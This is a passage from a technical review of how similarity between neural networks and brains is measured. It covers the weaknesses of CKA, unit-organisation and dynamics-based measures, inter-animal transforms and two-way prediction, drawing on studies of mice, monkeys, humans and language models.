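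Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. They keep a share ρ of the inputs in place and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the old and new codes approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √R,

where m is the average centred response to the inputs that stay, s is the average squared length of all the centred responses, and R is the participation ratio. In the example, the responses to inputs 1 and 2 average to zero, so the limit is zero. If one image out of 10,000 ends up far from the rest, the first factor is about 0.0001, so a single outlier can bring CKA close to zero.

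Davari and colleagues then retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs the same while pushing the CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen pattern. Its accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to 85.5 when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and to 85.4 when they made them as different as possible. They could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. In the network whose layers they had made similar, part of one category had moved far away from everything else, much as in the theorem, although the training had not specified how to change the scores.

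Ordinary training has no such aim, and Davari and colleagues accept that the worst cases may never arise in many applications. But language models produce extreme activations even when nobody is trying to cause them, so Huh and colleagues clipped these activations before comparing models.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain why similar behaviour doesn't require similar representations. They define usable information as what a chosen class of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. They count two representations as similar if allowed maps can recover each from the other, and as functionally similar for a task if each network's later stages work equally well on the other's mapped representation. Exact recovery in both directions guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer depends only on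 the input, provided that applying two allowed maps in a row gives another allowed map. Functional similarity doesn't guarantee recovery, because two networks can solve the same task while keeping different irrelevant details. For example, the recurrent networks of Safaie and colleagues reached accurately with dissimilar dynamics.

The argument requires maps in both directions because a layer can usually predict the next layer, but the later layer may have lost information the earlier one had. It also implies that similarity depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega tested image models on 100 categories and on the 20 broader groups that contain them. Pairs of layers were almost always at least as interchangeable on the broad groups as on the 100 categories.

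One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 models, measuring similarity by the share of variance that a map could recover. As this share approached 1, so did the probability that one layer could replace the other while keeping at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with much lower shares also met this threshold. All the comparisons were between image models of the same broad type.

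In practice, nobody gets exact recovery, and a score slightly below 1 doesn't give the guarantee that exact recovery would. The missing variance may be noise or information the task needs. BERT's classifier had lost 17 percentage points of accuracy by the time the CKA distance exceeded the distance between models trained from different seeds.

### Same arrangement of digits, different organisation of units

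Two networks may arrange their inputs alike and give the same answers, yet divide the work differently among their units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Johannes Bertram and colleagues deliberately produced such networks. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and studied a layer of 800 units, each with a preferred digit that evoked its strongest average response. An extra training penalty made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike and units with different preferred digits respond less alike. The researchers trained 20 networks with this penalty and 20 without it, using different seeds, and accuracy stayed around 98.5 per cent.

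They compared how the units were organised by treating each unit as a point and placing units with similar responses close together. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures how well the distances within one cloud of points match those within another. RSA does roughly the same for inputs, but the Gromov–Wasserstein method also has to find a pairing between the points.

| | Baseline networks | Clustered networks |
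|---|---|---|
| Procrustes R² with baseline | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| CKA with baseline | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA with baseline | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of unit organisation to baseline | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on clean digits, % | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits, % | 31.8 | 28.2 |

Procrustes, CKA and RSA scores did not differ statistically significantly, while the similarity of unit organisation fell by almost half. The clustered networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits. In their second convolutional layer, channels that preferred the same digit had more similar weights.

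Part of this result was predictable, because all three scores ignore rotations, which can change how sharply units are tuned. The new finding is that training can produce networks that differ in this way with little loss of accuracy. Soft matching, which is sensitive to tuning, might have detected the difference, but Bertram and colleagues did not include it. Extreme clustering did lower the standard scores. In a series of runs with increasing penalties, a penalty five times stronger lowered RSA with the baseline to 0.90 and Procrustes R² to 0.93, while the similarity of unit organisation fell to 0.28.

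The evidence that the networks behave differently is weaker. The gap on blurred digits was significant when the researchers averaged the three strongest levels of blur, but not at any single level. The clustered networks were also slightly but significantly less accurate on clean digits, so they may have been slightly worse overall. Because the penalty both sharpened the units' tuning and changed their connections, the researchers can't tell which of these affected robustness. The experiment used one kind of small network, one easy task and essentially one manipulation. Nobody has yet tested the measure of unit organisation on a comparison between a model and a brain whose circuits are known to differ.

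Bertram and colleagues also analysed recordings from the mouse retina, whose output neurons fall into distinct types. They took two samples of about 100 neurons, one spread evenly across the population and the other drawn from ten tight, widely separated groups. Both closely matched the full population, with a Procrustes R² of 0.96 for the spread sample and 0.97 for the grouped one. In a separate test, they kept only the 5 per cent of neurons that contributed most to the first principal component. These neurons came from one small region of the cloud of points and left out most of the types, yet they largely reproduced the full population's scores. So a high score doesn't show that a sample includes every type of neuron. However, each sample came from the recordings it was compared with, and the animals saw only a narrow range of moving patterns.

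### Same path, different dynamics

Mechanism also includes the rule that carries activity from one moment to the next. Shuffling the moments in two recordings in the same way does not change their Procrustes, CCA or CKA scores. These scores therefore compare the states that the two systems pass through, but not the rules that produce them.

Suppose activity in two systems runs 8, 4, 2, 1. The first system halves its own activity at every step, and the second copies an outside input that has the same values. Every measure gives them a perfect score. If we add 2 to the activity at the second step, the first system continues 6, 3, 1.5, while the second continues 6, 2, 1 because its activity at each later step depends only on the input.

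Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares estimates of the rules by which states change over time, instead of the states themselves. In the version that Bertram and colleagues used, the analyst reduces each recording to at most 15 principal components and appends several earlier time points to each time point. The analyst then fits a matrix A that predicts the next extended state x from the current one, so that x(t + 1) ≈ Ax(t). The distance between two systems is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − QA₂Qᵀ‖ over all rotations Q. Q appears twice because rotating a system's axes changes both the rule's input and output states.

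This method can distinguish systems whose states look alike but change differently over time. It can't distinguish the two systems in the example using only their undisturbed paths, because it would fit a factor of 0.5 to both. It also ignores rotations, so it doesn't help determine how units are organised. In the retina, the spread samples scored 0.81 and the grouped samples scored 0.82.

Random fluctuations can show what the average path doesn't, because each one acts as a small disturbance. Half of every fluctuation carries over to the next step in the first system, and none of it does in the second. Averaging over trials removes the fluctuations, while noise-aware distances take them into account. For one unit at one moment, a simple version adds the squared difference between the two systems' average responses to the squared difference between their standard deviations. This may not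 separate the systems, because their fluctuations could be equally large. A distance that also includes correlations between moments would separate them, since successive fluctuations correlate at 0.5 in the first system (once they have settled) and at 0 in the second. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* describes such a distance.

Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023) use another method, MARBLE, in *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*. For each recorded state, MARBLE uses the direction in which activity moves from that state and from its neighbours. A neural network turns each local pattern of flow into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two systems is the distance between their collections of lists. The analyst has to say which trials belong to the same condition, but doesn't have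 to match moments between systems.

Researchers tested MARBLE on recurrent networks trained to report whether a stimulus had appeared in both of two periods. The networks learned two solutions. In one, different units specialised in each of the two possible stimuli, and in the other, units responded to both. CCA scores distinguished the two solutions. The researchers then weakened the stimulus, and below a certain strength performance dropped from perfect to chance. CCA scores showed no trend as the activity changed, but MARBLE's distances followed the change in stimulus strength.

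The test suited MARBLE better than CCA, because trials varied in length and CCA needs matched time points. Gosztolai and colleagues accept that CCA is valid when the average trial closely resembles individual trials, and suggest that this explains its success across animals. Practised reaching movements probably meet that condition, but slower decisions may not, because each animal may decide at a different moment.

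### What the choice of invariance excuses

Defenders of the standard measures can accept nearly all of this. A score measures similarity only up to the transformations it ignores, so staying the same when the units reorganise doesn't make a rotation-invariant score wrong. Bertram and colleagues agree that nobody designed RSA, CKA or Procrustes to establish that two circuits are the same. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* likewise treats geometry, the tuning of units and linearly accessible information as separate aspects of similarity, each with its own measures. Bo and colleagues add that networks with spare capacity can produce the same outputs by different internal means, so a valid measure need not always agree with behaviour.

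*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that researchers shouldn't generally expect similarity scores to correlate with behaviour. But if two networks' outputs differ substantially, and differences in the final classification layer can't explain this, their representations must differ at some layer. A measure that gives near-perfect scores at every layer of such a pair is therefore ignoring or underweighting a difference that affects their outputs.

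The defence works for differences that a measure ignores by design, such as the reorganised units in the digit networks, but not for CKA's result on BERT. CKA and Procrustes ignore the same changes, such as rotations, but deleting principal components is not one of them, and Procrustes detected the loss earlier. CKA gave the deleted directions very little weight, and a researcher who chose it for its invariance would have had no warning of that.

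## Using the match between animals to judge a model of the brain

Every measure so far has required the analyst to decide in advance which differences don't matter. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose basing that decision on how animals differ from each other. If two healthy mice differ in some way, we shouldn't fault a model of the mouse brain for differing from a mouse in the same way. We should allow exactly as much flexibility in fitting the model to a mouse as we need to match one mouse to another.

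The proposal takes the idea of an inter-animal transform class from the philosophy of neuroscience. This class is the smallest set of functions that predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other, as relabellings are a proper subset of linear maps. Strictness only decides between classes that are equally accurate.

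Nobody can search every possible class, so Thobani and colleagues tried a few known ones. They measured how well each class predicted responses in the same brain area of another subject, and whether it could still tell different areas apart. For the second test they used the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is an area's average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. Suppose a very strict class gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, so that s = 0.11. A very loose class might give 0.15 and 0.30, so that s = 0.50, and one in between 0.2 and 0.8, so that s = 0.75. The strict class does worst in this made-up example because it can't recognise the same area in two animals.

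### Copies of one network in place of animals

Thobani and colleagues first tried the method on artificial "animals", in which they could observe every unit. These were copies of an image network that is a leading model of mouse visual cortex, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The team replaced the network's activation function with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), followed by noise like that of real neurons. They recorded responses to 10,000 images and used 80 per cent of them for fitting.

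Ridge regression (linear prediction with a penalty on large weights) predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, but the copies' inputs to their activation functions were close to linearly related at every layer. The activation function makes the copies less linearly related, and the next layer's weights reverse this, a pattern Thobani and colleagues call zippering.

For example, suppose a unit in one copy receives the inputs −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in another copy receives 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying by −1 turns the first set of inputs into the second. The outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 for the first unit and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 for the second, and no straight line relates them. The zippering transform therefore undoes the activation function, applies a fitted linear map and then reapplies the activation function. It predicted the copies' responses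 much better than regression did. A seven-layer network fitted to a million responses predicted them hardly any better, so zippering was probably close to the best prediction possible.

### Mice and people

The activation function of a real neuron is unknown, so for animals Thobani and colleagues used an approximate version. They rescaled the firing rates to bring their distribution closer to normal, fitted a linear map and applied an exponential function. The mouse data came from six brain areas in 31 mice that saw 118 visual stimuli 50 times each. The researchers predicted the responses of one mouse's neurons from the pooled neurons of other mice. The human data were brain scans showing how seven visual areas responded to 1,000 pictures.

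| Allowed maps | Accuracy between network copies | Accuracy between mice | Accuracy between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching of units | Lowest | Lowest | Low |
| Ridge regression | Moderate | Higher | Highest |
| Zippering | Near the limit | Highest | Close to ridge regression |

Soft matching was also worse than ridge regression at telling areas or layers apart in all three populations. Between copies, the seven-layer network was about as accurate as zippering, but it blurred the differences between layers. In people, regression that used only a few voxels for each prediction did worse than ridge regression on both tests.

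Thobani and colleagues suggest that zippering had no advantage in people because each voxel pools so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears. If so, the class they found depends on the scanner as well as the brain, and a class found with scans may not suit recordings of single neurons.

### Whether a rotation would have been enough

Zippering and linear regression each include maps that the other lacks, so neither is stricter by the formal definition. The case for zippering therefore rests on its accuracy and on how well it tells brain areas apart. Thobani and colleagues didn't test rotations, which would be a better candidate than general linear maps if they were equally accurate, so the results don't settle the dispute between Procrustes analysis and CCA.

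A fair test would have to account for noise, which makes looser classes of map look necessary. Even if two animals have identical codes, noise lowers the correlations between their recorded responses. A linear map can then reduce its error by shrinking the less predictable directions, as it did between language models, but a rotation can't, so the linear map would fit better even though the codes are the same. Thobani and colleagues corrected for noise in the responses they predicted, but they call noise in the responses used as predictors a major open problem.

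Recording only some of the neurons has a similar effect, because regression can approximate a missing counterpart by mixing other neurons and soft matching can't. But missing neurons can't fully explain the result, since soft matching also did worst between network copies, where no counterpart was missing. Analysts could estimate the size of both effects by simulating animals whose codes differ only by a rotation or a relabelling, with realistic noise and numbers of neurons, and checking which class of mapping gives the best match.

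Thobani and colleagues also considered only a few candidate classes of mapping. They expect the true class to lie between soft matching and zippering, with linear maps that can mix only certain groups of neurons, and they hope to learn it from larger data sets.

### What one-way prediction hides

The neural responses of two animals should predict each other, so this approach requires a model to predict the brain and the brain to predict the model. Most studies test only whether the model predicts the brain. Suppose a model has 50 units. Ten copy the neurons in a recording exactly, and the other 40 do something unrelated. The model predicts every neuron perfectly, but the neurons predict only a fifth of its units.

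Training encourages nearby units in topographic networks to respond alike, as neurons in visual cortex do. Predicting human brain scans from the models hardly separated these networks from ordinary ones. When Thobani and colleagues instead predicted the models from the scans, topographic networks with an intermediate spatial constraint clearly did best. Soft matching had favoured the same networks, but by a smaller margin.

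Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found the same kind of asymmetry in macaque inferior temporal cortex. Models predicted neurons much better than neurons predicted models, while prediction between monkeys was symmetric. Part of the gap may arise because thousands of model units are available as predictors, but far fewer neurons are. A fairer test would be whether one monkey's neurons predict the model's units as well as they predict another monkey's neurons.

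Training can change the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an image network with a penalty that controlled how quickly variance falls from one principal component to the next. Recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex explained 12 per cent of the ordinary network's responses and 29 per cent for the network whose variance fell fastest. The harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. These figures imply that the model's prediction of the neurons fell from somewhere above 40 per cent to about 33, a larger loss than the "modest reductions" the paper describes. The network's activity also filled fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to predict whether or not it is more like a brain's.

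Even a brain-to-brain comparison can set too low a bar when a model is used to predict brain activity. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. In almost every visual area, the best models predicted a person's scan at least as well as another person's scan did. This bar is low because the other person's scan is noisy and a model's activity isn't. Predicting each person's scan from the average of the other nine set a substantially higher bar.

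Höfling and colleagues then used RSA to compare each visual area in one person with every visual area in another. Each area's profile of similarities was highly consistent across people, but no model reproduced these profiles as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores but reproduced most areas' profiles poorly. A model layer that predicts early and late visual areas equally well may be useful for prediction, but it is a poor model of either area.

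*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) likewise replaces the single score with a profile of which dimensions of a brain's responses a source recovers. It uses the variation between human brains to set a threshold. In 23 of 29 pairs of a trained network and a random one with the same architecture, the two networks differed by more than that threshold.

### Separately trained copies as a yardstick for AI models

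The same procedure could test whether two AI models share a code. An analyst would train several copies of model A from different seeds, find the strictest class of maps that predicts one copy's responses from another's, and use only that class to predict between model B and the copies, in both directions. If these predictions are as accurate as those among the copies, B would be indistinguishable from another run of A on this test.

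Most of the difficulties with recordings disappear with artificial networks, because the analyst can read every unit without noise and use as many inputs as needed. The analyst can also read the inputs to the activation functions directly. This matters for rectified linear units, which turn every negative input into zero, so the analyst can't recover those inputs from the outputs.

The strictest option, matching units one by one, already fails between copies of some models. De Varda and colleagues found that copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed matched poorly this way, so it would be unreasonable to require a different model to match Pythia's individual units closely. Researchers could check whether a rotation is enough to align such copies.

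The answer depends on which copies of a model count as the population. Copies that differ only in their seed will usually need a stricter class of mappings than copies that also differ in their training data, so fewer outside models will pass. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that changing seeds may not resemble the way real brains vary. Models A and B may also need different classes, in which case researchers should report the result under each. Training several copies of the largest models just to set a standard would be very expensive.

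### A model trained on mouse recordings

Models that learn directly from recordings show why predicting neurons well isn't enough. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that predicts mouse visual cortex activity from video. The study compared the network's internal stages with recordings from the mouse retina and V1, using moving gratings, lines and dots as stimuli.

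| Comparison with V1 | First layer | Fifth layer | Recurrent stage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| RSA | −0.11 | −0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Dynamical similarity | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The fifth layer and the recurrent stage had the same CCA score but very different RSA scores. CCA used only three principal components from each system, so it may have missed a lot. The first layer scored high on dynamical similarity, which Bertram and colleagues attribute to repeating patterns in the stimuli rather than to similar processing.

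Individual units showed mismatches with V1 that the scores had not revealed. Many output units responded only briefly, unlike V1 neurons, and the stage just before the output split into sharply separate groups, whereas V1 varies smoothly. The study reports no scores between mice, so it is hard to say whether a CCA score of 0.39 is low.

### Aligning people who saw different pictures

Finding the right class for a population requires subjects who received the same inputs, but subjects in large studies often receive different ones. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* avoids this requirement by using a pretrained image network. Each person has a separate encoder that turns a scan into 32 numbers, and one shared decoder must reconstruct the image network's activity from them. Two people who saw different pictures of dogs should therefore end up with similar numbers.

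The researchers trained this method on pictures that only one person had seen. They then compared it with the Procrustes maps described earlier on the 128 pictures not used to fit either. The average correlation between people was 0.64 with the new method and 0.45 with Procrustes. Using one person's response to find another's response to the same picture succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time with the new method, compared with 18.4 per cent with Procrustes and 0.8 per cent by guessing.

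The new method is nonlinear and also learned from roughly ten times as many pictures per person, so the comparison with Procrustes doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of map. The new method's lead also shrank when the shared space had more dimensions. In a test that matched pictures reconstructed from brain activity with the originals, its accuracy was 76.7 per cent against 49.5 for Procrustes at 32 dimensions, and 86.5 against 81.3 at 512.

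Using the shared space to test whether the image network resembles the brain would be circular, because the space favours whatever that network represents.

### A yardstick from one task

A model can match the animals on one task but not on another. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* used CCA to compare the motor cortex of two monkeys with recurrent networks that controlled a simulated six-muscle arm. Some networks first learned to reach between many points, while others trained only on reaches from a centre to eight targets. The table gives the area under the curve of ten canonical correlations during the eight-target task.

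| Compared with the monkey | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from monkey recordings | 7.40 | 7.27 |
| Network trained on reaches among 25 points | 7.54 | 7.15 |
| Network trained on reaches among 8 points | 7.06 | 6.64 |
| Network trained on 12 versions of the eight-target task | 6.92 | 6.46 |
| Network trained on one version of the eight-target task | 6.24 | 5.85 |

The network with the broadest training was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline for both monkeys. The networks all did about equally well on the first three correlations and differed only from the fourth onwards, so a summary of the strongest few would have missed these differences.

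The baseline is a doubtful measure of similarity between animals. CCA is symmetric, so averaging over all pairs of sessions from the two monkeys would give both monkeys the same baseline. Their baselines differ, which suggests that each compares sessions from a single monkey. Even a comparison between the two monkeys would cover only one pair of animals, which can't show how much similarity normally varies between pairs.

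The ranking reversed when the monkeys saw two targets at once and reached for them in sequence. Networks trained from scratch on double reaches matched the recordings better than networks that had first learned single reaches, by both CCA and dynamical similarity analysis. The researchers conclude that the motor cortex plans the two reaches as a unit. A researcher who had tested only single reaches would have picked the wrong network for double reaches, though the evidence for the reversal comes from one data set with 118 units.
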